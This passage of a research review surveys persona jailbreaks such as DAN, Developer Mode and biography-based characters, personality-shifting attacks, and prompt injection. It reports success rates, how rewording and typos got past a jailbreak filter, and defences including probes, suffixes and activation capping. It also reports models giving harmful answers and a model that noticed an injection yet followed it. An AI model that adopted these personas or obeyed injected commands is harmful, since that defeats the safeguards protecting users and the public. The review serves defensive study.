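| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions include requests for legal advice, financial advice and campaign material, which the models often answered without one. For questions about illegal activity, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with the average jailbreak prompt and 100% with the best one. For political lobbying, the average jailbreak lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Some personas interfered with the task. Under one of them, the model declined to write campaign emails because its role was to satisfy men's desires.

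Liu and colleagues also found that two of their eight categories of test questions, political campaigning and government decisions, had no effective restrictions. Without those two categories, their 78 jailbreak prompts succeeded in 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4. On GPT-4, none of 25 direct attempts to get answers about illegal activities succeeded, but 69.6% of attempts with a jailbreak prompt did.

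Both studies show that people with no technical skill could defeat the safety training of 2023 models by pasting in copied text. The averages are weaker evidence of how well jailbreaking works in general, because users had already selected many of these prompts for their success.

### Renaming and revision

Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of DAN in 200 attempts each, and the later versions succeeded more often. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. The researchers attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having begun to block older versions. The later versions may also have been better written, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

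New names appeared alongside the new version numbers, including DUDE, BetterDAN, AntiGPT and PersonGPT. Developer Mode was a more substantial change. It presented the unrestricted persona as a hidden testing mode of ChatGPT itself, and included the claim that the model's training data ended too early to cover this mode. This false claim to authority makes the prompt an injection as well as a jailbreak. Prompts in this group averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the group containing the original DAN. According to Piet and colleagues, a version of Developer Mode was the most popular prompt on JailbreakChat on 9 June 2023. By the end of October, the original DAN group had stopped spreading.

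Shen and colleagues also tested their prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, then fell to 10.3% on the November version. The success rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt hardly changed, so the model had not become stricter about the questions. When the researchers put a harmless arithmetic problem inside one of the blocked prompts, the November version refused to answer it. They infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

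Small changes to the wording weakened this safeguard. The best prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time on the November version, but adding typing errors to 10% of its words raised the rate to 85.7%. A user whose prompt had stopped working therefore had good reason to rename the persona and reword the text before inventing a new method.

Most revision seems to have been gradual. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so it still recognised the great majority of later jailbreaks. However, much of their data was simulated. They chose each day's prompts according to votes on JailbreakChat, which are only a rough guide to what people used.

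### Use in 2025 and 2026

*JailbreaksOverTime* appeared in April 2025, but its prompts end in December 2023. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) has a similar limitation, because the 2.2 million conversations it analysed came from older public logs. In them, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

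That study can't show how common persona prompts were, because it defined jailbreaks by toxic language. An abusive message counted as an attempt even if the user wanted nothing forbidden, while a politely worded DAN prompt that obtained a calm explanation of a crime might not have counted.

Researchers still use this family of attacks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) includes DAN, AIM, Developer Mode and a prompt with two characters in its set of attacks. Its Developer Mode prompt gives 2024 as the end of the model's knowledge, whereas the 2023 original gave 2021, so somebody has updated it. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), which describes a method for finding new attacks, still gives DAN as an example of an imaginary scenario that bypasses safety rules. But researchers often keep old attacks for comparison, so their appearance in these papers doesn't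 show that users still rely on them or that they still work.

Because developers soon block known prompts, Jin and colleagues broke their 78 prompts into fragments and had language models assemble them into new scenarios, revising each scenario up to ten times when the target model refused. They report success rates for these new scenarios of 70.8% on GPT-4o and 68.2% on Claude 3.7. Neither model is current, so how well this family of attacks works on today's models is still an open question.

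### Which part does the work

A collection can show that a feature of prompts is common, but the feature may be common because people copy it rather than because it works. For example, jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, perhaps because users believed longer prompts worked better. Among the 55 prompts tested, however, the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and could easily have arisen by chance.

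At least 13% of replies to the two-voice "Opposite" prompts were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the original DAN group. Shen and colleagues attribute the toxicity to an instruction for the second persona to insult the first one's answer. That plausibly explains the tone of the replies, but it doesn't show whether the two-voice format makes a forbidden answer more likely. The groups also differ in many other ways.

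Even an ordinary role can greatly change a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested everyday role prompts from a public dataset that Shen and colleagues had also used. A philosophy-tutor role raised susceptibility by 50 percentage points, while a software performance engineer role lowered it by 10. Neither the type of role nor the surface wording readily explained the differences. Some of a DAN prompt's success might therefore come simply from giving the model a role, and the penalty or the second answer might add little. Testing this would require changing one part of the prompt at a time.

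## Experiments on persona attacks

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a persona better than collected prompts can, because researchers write the personas themselves and give a model the same requests with and without them. Most of these experiments use one persona instead of the two voices of persona splitting, but they test the same idea, that a model may answer in character a question it would refuse as an assistant.

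### Persona modulation

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) matched the character to the request instead of using one all-purpose character like DAN. For example, they had the model play an "aggressive propagandist" for a request about spreading disinformation. GPT-4 invented the characters and wrote the prompts, so the researchers had to write only one jailbreak by hand, the one that made GPT-4 act as their assistant.

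The experiments used one request for each of 43 kinds of forbidden content. With five personas per request, three prompts per persona and three replies per prompt, this gave 1,935 replies from each model. Another 20 replies to each request were collected without a persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
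|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The true rates were probably higher, because GPT-4 missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample of 300 that the researchers labelled by hand. Of the replies it flagged, 91% were harmful. But the attack worked best on requests that needed only an offensive opinion. Averaged over the three models, it succeeded 96% of the time for xenophobia and 81% for sexism. A model needs no dangerous knowledge to produce a bigoted speech, so these figures are weak evidence about whether a persona can extract instructions for a crime. Shah and colleagues did obtain such instructions from GPT-4 when a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack, but they give only examples and no success rate.

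For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the persona went into the system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users cannot change. The experiment therefore shows what a developer with access to the model could do. The attack might be weaker when a user types it into a chat.

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) reported that they could not reproduce persona modulation because the model flagged every request as a violation of its rules. This is weak evidence against the original result, because they used ChatGPT-3.5, which Shah's team had not tested, and Shah's team had withheld its prompts for safety reasons. Collu and colleagues concluded that a character defined by little more than a job title is too easy to recognise, and set out to build more elaborate ones.

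### From a name to a biography

In their attack, the researchers give the model a long biography of a character whose work and personality would make it natural to have forbidden knowledge, then address the request to that character. Unlike users of a DAN prompt, they never tell the model that it is free of its rules. They expected the model to infer the character's attitude from the biography and answer accordingly.

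They took 40 questions from the set that Shen and colleagues had used, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, and asked them in four ways. The first was a direct request. The second asked the model to play someone described only by an ordinary name, such as James Smith. The third also gave only a name, but one that a model had produced when asked to invent a villain, such as Marcus Blackwood. The fourth used a full biography. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered, including answers with a warning. Where the researchers tried several names, it gives the range.

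| How the researchers asked | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary name | 4–5 | 13–14 |
| Villain's name | 2–27 | 27–31 |
| Full biography | 38 | 40 |

Given only a name as a persona, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27 questions as Marcus Blackwood but only four as Dr. Cynthia Harrington, a name from the same source. Collu and colleagues suggest that her title made her seem trustworthy. Notorious real people such as Hitler and Pablo Escobar were less effective personas because the models detected the user's intent. An invented name can apparently suggest a type of person without revealing that intent.

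The effect of replacing a name with a biography is harder to interpret because the questions were also assigned differently. Each named character was tested on all 40 questions, while each biography described a specialist, such as a hacker or a scammer, who was tested only on the ten questions in that field. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching the character to the question. A fairer comparison would also test the specialists on questions outside their fields.

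One experiment was closer to persona splitting. The researchers had a character hear a voice in its head and used the voice to give it orders. The character's answers had been vague and poetic, but became more useful after the voice told it to pretend to make video tutorials. The researchers demonstrated this once and did not measure how often it worked.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

In the version they published in April 2026, Collu and colleagues automated the attack and ran it on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. They made 20 attempts at each of the 40 requests and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4.1 mini answered all 40, and GPT-4o mini answered 39.

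Most of these requests succeeded repeatedly over 20 attempts. GPT-4.1 mini gave a harmful answer with no warning in about 89% of conversations, based on adding up the researchers' counts for individual requests. Hate speech was the main exception, at about 72%, and one hate speech request produced such an answer in only three of its 20 attempts.

The figures for GPT-4o mini leave out some refusals. A second copy of the target model helped write the attack, and this copy sometimes refused to phrase the request. The researchers treated those cases as software faults and discarded 113 of the 800 conversations, nearly all about hate speech. These included every attempt at the one request that GPT-4o mini did not answer. Among the conversations they kept, about 90% produced a harmful answer with no warning. If the discarded ones count as failures, the rate falls to about 77%. The refusals would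 not stop an attacker who can use a more compliant model as the helper or write the request by hand, so which figure is more useful depends on the attacker.

GPT-4o mini also served as the judge. It read each request and reply, then scored the reply 0 for a refusal, 1 for an answer with a warning or ethical disclaimer, and 2 for an answer without one. The researchers scored 100 random replies themselves and agreed with the judge on 97. In the other three, the judge missed an ethical remark in a reply that was still dangerous, so the disagreements did not affect whether the attack counted as a success.

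There is much less evidence on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The researchers report success in "2 out of 2" scenarios for each model, with 20 attempts per scenario. Gemini refused three of the 40 initial requests. DeepSeek gave a harmful answer every time in one scenario and 15 times in the other. In the remaining five attempts, it began to display the dangerous information and then replaced it with a refusal, apparently because a separate filter reacted to the text. A user watching or recording the screen could still have read the information.

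These results show that two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 were highly vulnerable to new personas. They can't show how vulnerable Gemini or DeepSeek was across many kinds of request, because two scenarios are too few and the researchers chose both from a set on which the attack had already worked.

### Whether the answers were useful

Alexandra Souly and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that researchers had overrated many jailbreaks because their scoring methods counted empty or useless answers as successes. Their own scorer, StrongREJECT, gives no credit for a refusal and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are. They also found that jailbreaks that overcame a model's safety training tended to make its answers worse.

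Persona attacks are particularly prone to this problem, because a model can stay in character without being informative. For example, Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, used a prompt called JB, which makes the model answer first as ChatGPT and then as an unrestricted character. Asked about avoiding consent rules for personal data, the model refused as ChatGPT. The unrestricted character also said that it couldn't help directly, but offered to find resources that might contain the information. The reply gave the user no useful information, yet the automatic evaluator, which ran on GPT-4.1, labelled it harmful.

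The evaluator also labelled a reply harmful for listing programming languages that people use to write malware. The reply is accurate and answers the question, but the languages are common ones such as Python and C++. An attacker gains little from a full answer to a nearly harmless question, so how much a persona attack achieves depends on the questions as well as the answers.

Collu and colleagues' three-point scale separates answers with warnings from answers without them, but does not separate accurate instructions from plausible nonsense. The researchers observed that some replies were general until the user asked for more detail, and that later replies often named specific tools. This suggests that at least some answers had practical content, although nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

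This criticism weakens the absolute rates more than the comparison between direct requests and biographies. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from answering one question to answering 38, so the biography clearly changed what the model would discuss. Measuring how much a criminal would gain from those answers would require testing their quality, preferably with experts who also knew what an ordinary web search would find.

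### When the personality changes but the rules do not

*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" in a different sense, to mean changing the personality that a developer has given a chatbot. For example, if a developer instructs a tutor to be patient and agreeable, the attacker tries to make it irritable. The paper's attack, PHISH, fills the user's side of the conversation with statements from personality tests, together with answers that fit the opposite personality.

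The researchers measured personality with questionnaires for the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait gets a score from 1 to 5, so it can move by at most 4 points. Their measure of success is

100 / (4*n*) × the sum of max(0, *d* × (score after − score before))

Here *n* is the number of traits under attack, and *d* is +1 for a trait the attacker wants to raise and −1 for one the attacker wants to lower. For example, if the attacker wants to lower two traits, and one falls from 5 to 2 and the other from 5 to 4, the total movement is 4 points out of a possible 8, and the success rate is 50%. Because the rate measures how far the scores move, a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of attacks worked.

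On one of the questionnaires, PHISH moved the traits by 70% to 96% of the possible distance in seven of the eight models, including 90% on GPT-4o and 82% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the eighth, ChatHaruhi, a role-playing model trained on fixed characters, it moved them by 45%. Sandhan and colleagues put all the cues in a single message for these main results. In a separate test on GPT-4o, they spread the cues over several turns, five per turn, and the targeted trait moved further as the conversation went on.

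Some of this may be imitation. The cues are questionnaire items with answers, and the test consists of more questionnaire items, so a model could score highly by continuing the pattern. Sandhan and colleagues argue against this explanation because describing the opposite personality with adjectives and metaphors had much less effect on most models. But those descriptions were not questions and answers, so they gave the model no such pattern to continue. The researchers also tested realistic conversations about tutoring, mental health and customer support, in which human judges and GPT-5 rated the replies. There the shift reached only about 30% even on the more vulnerable models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. This is much less than the questionnaires suggested, though a mental health assistant that becomes even somewhat colder could still harm a user.

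PHISH overrides a personality instruction in the system prompt, while a jailbreak gets past the model's safety training. A tutor may refuse or agree to explain how to make a weapon whether it is irritable or cheerful. Sandhan and colleagues did not measure whether the altered models answered forbidden requests, so their results don't show that gradually changing a model's personality leads it to produce forbidden content.

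The attack also needs a victim other than the attacker, since a user who makes their own tutor rude mostly harms their own lesson. Sandhan and colleagues consider an attacker who can insert text into someone else's conversation, for instance through a compromised software integration.

### Defences that use personas

In an early version of their study, Collu and colleagues tested whether a good character could strengthen a model's guardrails rather than weaken them. The version published in 2026 leaves this test out. They put one of two defences into the system prompt. One told the model to act as a good Samaritan. The other told it to reply as though a panel of experts, including a lawyer and an ethical hacker, were reviewing each answer, though a single model still wrote the whole reply.

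The researchers tested the defences with 160 prompts, made by combining four jailbreak templates with their 40 questions. Without any defence, 114 of these prompts worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 89 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows how many of the working prompts each defence blocked. The two versions of the good Samaritan differ only in wording, and the second uses the attack's phrasing.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
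|---|---|---|
| Good Samaritan, first wording | 63 of 114 | 10 of 89 |
| Good Samaritan, second wording | 104 of 114 | 25 of 89 |
| Panel of experts | 106 of 114 | 33 of 89 |

The defences worked well on one model and poorly on the other. With the first wording of the good Samaritan defence, Gemini gave illicit information in response to 20 of the 71 prompts it had blocked without any defence. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes turned the good Samaritan into another character in the story, which may partly explain this. With the defences in place, the models also hesitated over harmless requests, such as how to make a fire, until the user explained that it was for camping. The researchers never found a version that allowed role-play with an unpleasant character while reliably withholding dangerous information.

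### Checking the answer with several models

A panel can also consist of separate calls to a model. Wit and Pang tested AutoDefense, a system that checks the finished answer before the user sees it. AutoDefense can use one, two or three agents. In the three-agent version, one agent analyzes the intention behind the answer, another infers what the user asked, and the third decides whether to block the answer. Wit and Pang collected 390 GPT-3.5 answers to each of three jailbreak templates, including the persona prompts JB and BetterDAN, and compared AutoDefense's decisions with the GPT-4.1 labels.

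| Template and number of agents | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| BetterDAN, one agent | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
| BetterDAN, two agents | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDAN, three agents | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB, one agent | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB, two agents | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
| JB, three agents | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |

With more agents, the system blocked fewer harmless answers but let through more harmful ones. Wit and Pang summarise this as better resistance to jailbreaks through fewer false negatives, but they use "false negative" to mean a harmless answer that the system blocks. The improvement is therefore in convenience, not security. Even the three-agent system is safer than no check, as it cut the overall success rate of JB from 55% to 36%, but that is still high.

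The researchers think JB's format confused the checkers. Its first voice often refuses, and the agents may treat the whole reply as safe because of that opening. If so, persona splitting can help an attacker both get the answer out of the model and disguise it from the filter. But the version of BetterDAN that Jin and colleagues analysed also asks for two answers, and three agents let through only 27% of its harmful replies, compared with 65% for JB, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Some of JB's apparent successes were also nearly empty answers, which a reasonable checker might well approve.

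### Optimising a defensive suffix

The defences above rely on human-written instructions. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, instead searched automatically for a string of tokens that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer appends this string to the user's message, and the user cannot change it.

The search alternates between attack and defence. It first picks, from a set of jailbreaks, the one that makes a harmful answer most likely despite the current suffix. It then changes the suffix, one token at a time, to minimise

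−log P(refusal | attack and suffix)

which is the same as making a refusal as likely as possible. After a number of such changes, it picks the strongest attack again. This prevents the suffix from becoming specialised against a single jailbreak.

Zhou and colleagues report that the suffix reduced the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2 in JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. Those figures are not specific to persona splitting. The method could include persona templates among its training attacks, but a newly written biography would be a different kind of attack from any of them. The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that protection extends to unfamiliar attacks, but experiments are needed to show how far it extends to long role-play conversations.

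Sandhan and colleagues tested three defences against PHISH. Reminding the model of its original personality slowed its change but did not prevent it. A warning about manipulation worked best at first, but failed once the attacker added enough cues. Paraphrasing the user's messages removed the cues only some of the time. A defence that passes a test with one short prompt may therefore fail against an attacker who adds cues over a long conversation.

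### Old templates and new personas

Fixed templates became less reliable once OpenAI began blocking them in 2023, and standard jailbreaks have since succeeded only 0–4% of the time in tests on six OpenAI models. The decline varies by developer. Sandhan and colleagues adapted DAN to change a chatbot's personality. On one questionnaire, their prompt had no effect on GPT-4o but shifted DeepSeek V3's score by 92% of the possible distance. The experiment measured personality, not safety, so it shows only that models differ in how readily they adopt a forced role.

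Newly written personas are harder to block because they have no fixed wording for a developer to recognise. They are also harder to study, since each team writes its own and an attack may fail only because the persona was a poor one. Collu and colleagues also found that models given a biography dropped the role when a request was too explicit. The models resisted hate speech more than the other categories, perhaps because words that name a minority are difficult to disguise.

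Collu's team and Sandhan's tested only models from 2025 and earlier, including several small, cheap versions, so the high success rates don't carry over to today's frontier models. A low success rate for DAN on a current model would not show that the model resists new personas. GPT-4.1 mini came out long after developers had begun blocking DAN, and it still answered all 40 requests when the persona was new. Collu's team told OpenAI and Google about its attack in December 2023 and DeepSeek in June 2025, and none of the three replied formally.

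## Measurements of how models represent speakers and personas

Experiments with persona prompts show how a model's answers change, but not what changes inside the model. Researchers with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. They have used these recordings to study how models represent the source of a passage and how role-play affects a model's usual character.

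### Linear probes

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the token came from a user. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers, without changing the model itself.

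The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a token's activation lies along it. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information it was trained to detect, but the model may not use that information.

### Role tags and writing style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure which role a model assigns to each token. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn either the tags or the writing style, because text inside user tags also tends to sound like a user. The researchers instead used passages of web text and wrapped each one in five role tags in turn: system, user, reasoning (the working that some models write before their reply), assistant and tool. Because every passage appeared with all five tags, the probe could not use its wording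 to identify the role and could learn only the effect of the tag.

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. Writing style almost completely determined the score, although the probes had learned only from tags.

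That was one conversation, but a larger test on four models gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and moved them from user tags into tool tags, where a command planted on a web page would appear when it reaches an agent. The messages still scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. They call this role confusion, meaning that text that imitates a role acquires that role's authority, whatever its tag.

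The probe divides 100% among five roles and has no option for "none of these". A score of 83% on untagged text therefore means that the text resembles tagged reasoning much more than it resembles the other four roles, not that the model is 83% certain.

### Role scores and attack success

To test whether these scores matter for injection, Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise. Each page contained the same planted command to send a private file to an outside server, in one of 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user, while others named a different source or used different formatting. They measured the user score of the command alone, then checked whether the agent obeyed it.

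Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest user scores to 70% at the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score. Stating where a command comes from can therefore shift the score, much as style does.

The paper also introduces an attack that inserts invented reasoning, written in the model's own style, into a user message or a web page. Restating the same argument in ordinary prose cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

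Unlike the probes alone, this rewording test can support the claim that style affects whether an attack succeeds. Texts that score highly as reasoning might succeed more often for another reason, such as better arguments. The test changed the style but kept the request and argument the same, so neither can explain the drop in success. Argument quality also seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

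Rewording also lowered the average reasoning score from 79% to 29%. Smaller changes had smaller effects. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the pronouns left the success rate at 58%, while changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%. Style therefore affects both the score and the success rate, but its effect on success might not come from the role the model assigns to the text. For example, the reworded text might sound less confident, and a model might give less weight to such text whatever its source.

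### Whether the model uses the direction

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, repeated the study on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and found effects in the same direction. He then tried to separate the effect of role from that of style by changing the model's activations but not the text.

His first method was steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction hardly changed the attack's success rate, and neither did steering along a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attempts, so the method may have been too weak. He next tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Replacing the activations of the invented reasoning with those of the reworded version reduced the success rate from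 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much.

Two other observations suggest that the probe's direction is not the cause. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and the score no longer predicted success among texts written in the same style. With only 16 requests, this evidence is suggestive at most.

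One of the paper's authors replied to Mogford that the probe detects a downstream effect of the model's role representation, so steering along the probe's direction need not change behaviour. The author considers the planted-command experiment stronger evidence than the rewording test, because the command never changed. The researchers measured the score before the agent replied, so the command's success could not have caused the score. A common cause of the score and compliance would have to vary with real tags, respond to plain statements about the source, and influence compliance. The author argues that anything meeting these conditions would be role itself or a component of it.

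This argument does not account for the possibility that a template raises the score and the success rate separately. For example, a statement that the user wrote the command might raise the command's user score and, independently, make the command harder to overlook. Ye and colleagues found that higher scores predicted success even among templates that all named the user as the source, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

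In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a direction that did change a model's choices, but only at some layers. They trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B to distinguish a command the user wanted carried out from the same command inside a note the user wanted summarised. The probe separated these two roles with an AUROC of 0.92 (chance is 0.5), even when quotation marks were misleading. They then ran the model on a question about the weather and a request for a sum, and copied the part of the activations along the role direction from one run to the other. At layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases. At layers 8 to 16 it never did, although the role was already readable before layer 18.

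A direction can be readable at a depth where changing it does not affect the model's choice. The experiment is weaker evidence about role itself. Both requests came from the user and differed only in the tool they needed, so the "role" direction must carry information about something besides role.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the character a model is playing is from its default character, which they call the Assistant. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers that another model judged had failed to express the role.

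The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role, and did the same with the model's ordinary answers to get a vector for the Assistant. They subtracted the average role vector from the Assistant vector to get the Assistant Axis, a direction that points from role-play in general towards the default character. A separate analysis of how the roles differed from one another found a similar direction in all three models, with reviewers and consultants near the Assistant end and bards and ghosts far from it.

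In one conversation, a persona prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant end, and it gave unethical advice. Requests for practical explanations gradually moved the activations back. In half of the reruns, the model then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport.

In a larger test, Qwen began conversations in each of the 275 roles and was then asked a harmful question. Conversations that started further from the Assistant end produced more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but the risk of harmful answers also depends on which character it has moved towards.

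*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific direction, which represents an evil character. In a model fine-tuned to have such a character, jailbreaks that matched it moved the activations strongly along this direction, while direct requests that failed left them near their usual level.

### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping a model near the Assistant end would make it safer. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen floor on the axis:

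*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of the activations along the axis, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 10 and the position is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6*v* and raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and the activations stay the same.

The researchers capped eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama at every token, then tested the models on persona jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' dataset. These jailbreaks had produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across the three original models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

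A 60% cut from those starting rates is a large improvement, but it would still leave harmful answers to roughly 26–35% of the prompts. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same kinds of test, so the benefit may be smaller on new attacks. Capping is unlikely to do much against indirect injection, because an agent can follow a planted command to forward an email while staying entirely in its ordinary character.

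### Persona splitting without a false source

Role confusion does not explain most persona splitting. A user who assigns the model two personas does so openly, so the model could identify every word as the user's and still comply. Ye and colleagues use role confusion to explain only jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role, and leave open whether it explains other kinds of attack. It might explain Developer Mode, a jailbreak presented as a hidden feature of ChatGPT.

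Persona splitting could instead work by weakening the connection between signs that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form. They measured how the activations differed between the two, first over the words of the request and then at the tokens that introduce the reply. A score of 1 means the difference was as strong under role-play as without it, and 0 means it had disappeared along the original direction.

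When role-play overcame a refusal, three models scored 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26–0.30. The activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that difference remained at the start of the reply. For most of the models, the prompts without role-play also had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could have affected the comparison. Gemma 2, which had no system message in either condition, showed the same pattern.

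The study also separately varied the three parts of its role-play prompts: a persona description, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. On average across four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12. The persona may therefore contribute less than the name "persona attack" implies. But these prompts described settings such as military intelligence and security testing, and had no second voice or points penalty, so the parts of a DAN prompt might contribute in different proportions.

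A persona also seems to modify the Assistant more than replace it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to Gemma 3 4B. At the three layers studied, ordinary answers shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with role-play, but only one, seven and four with stories the model wrote about characters. The personas were harmless, including a janitor and a dog, so the study does not show what an unrestricted persona retains of the Assistant. The results do suggest that playing a character differs internally from writing about one, even though jailbreak collections often group the two together.

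### Activations as a defence

A monitor that reads activations needs access to the model as it runs. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it by running an open-weight model, but a company that only sends text to a provider's model cannot install such a monitor itself. Outside researchers face the same restriction. Ye and colleagues tried their attack on OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models but could run their probes only on four open models from 2025. The models Lu and colleagues studied are no newer.

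*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two researchers at the security vendor Operant AI, compared injection detectors on newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Each model was tested with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts. One detector, an adapted role probe, measured how much the planted text resembled a system prompt. Another, Attention Tracker, measures how far a model's attention moves from the user's task to other text. A third, PIShield, is a probe trained to recognise prompts that contain an injection. The table gives each detector's AUROC separately for injections that the model followed and those it did not.

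| Detector | Qwen3.6, followed | Qwen3.6, not followed | Gemma 4, followed | Gemma 4, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield was best at detecting the injections that did no harm, perhaps because obvious injections are easy both to detect and to resist. The role probe did better on successful injections, which fits the role-confusion account, but its overall AUROC was only 0.71 on Qwen3.6 and 0.77 on Gemma 4. An operator who relied on it alone would miss many attacks or get many false alarms. Gupta and Tembey also describe earlier work in which probes had learned shortcuts, such as prompt length or source dataset.

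A model may fail to act safely even when its internal signal correctly indicates an injection. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly noted the risk but did nothing to avoid it.

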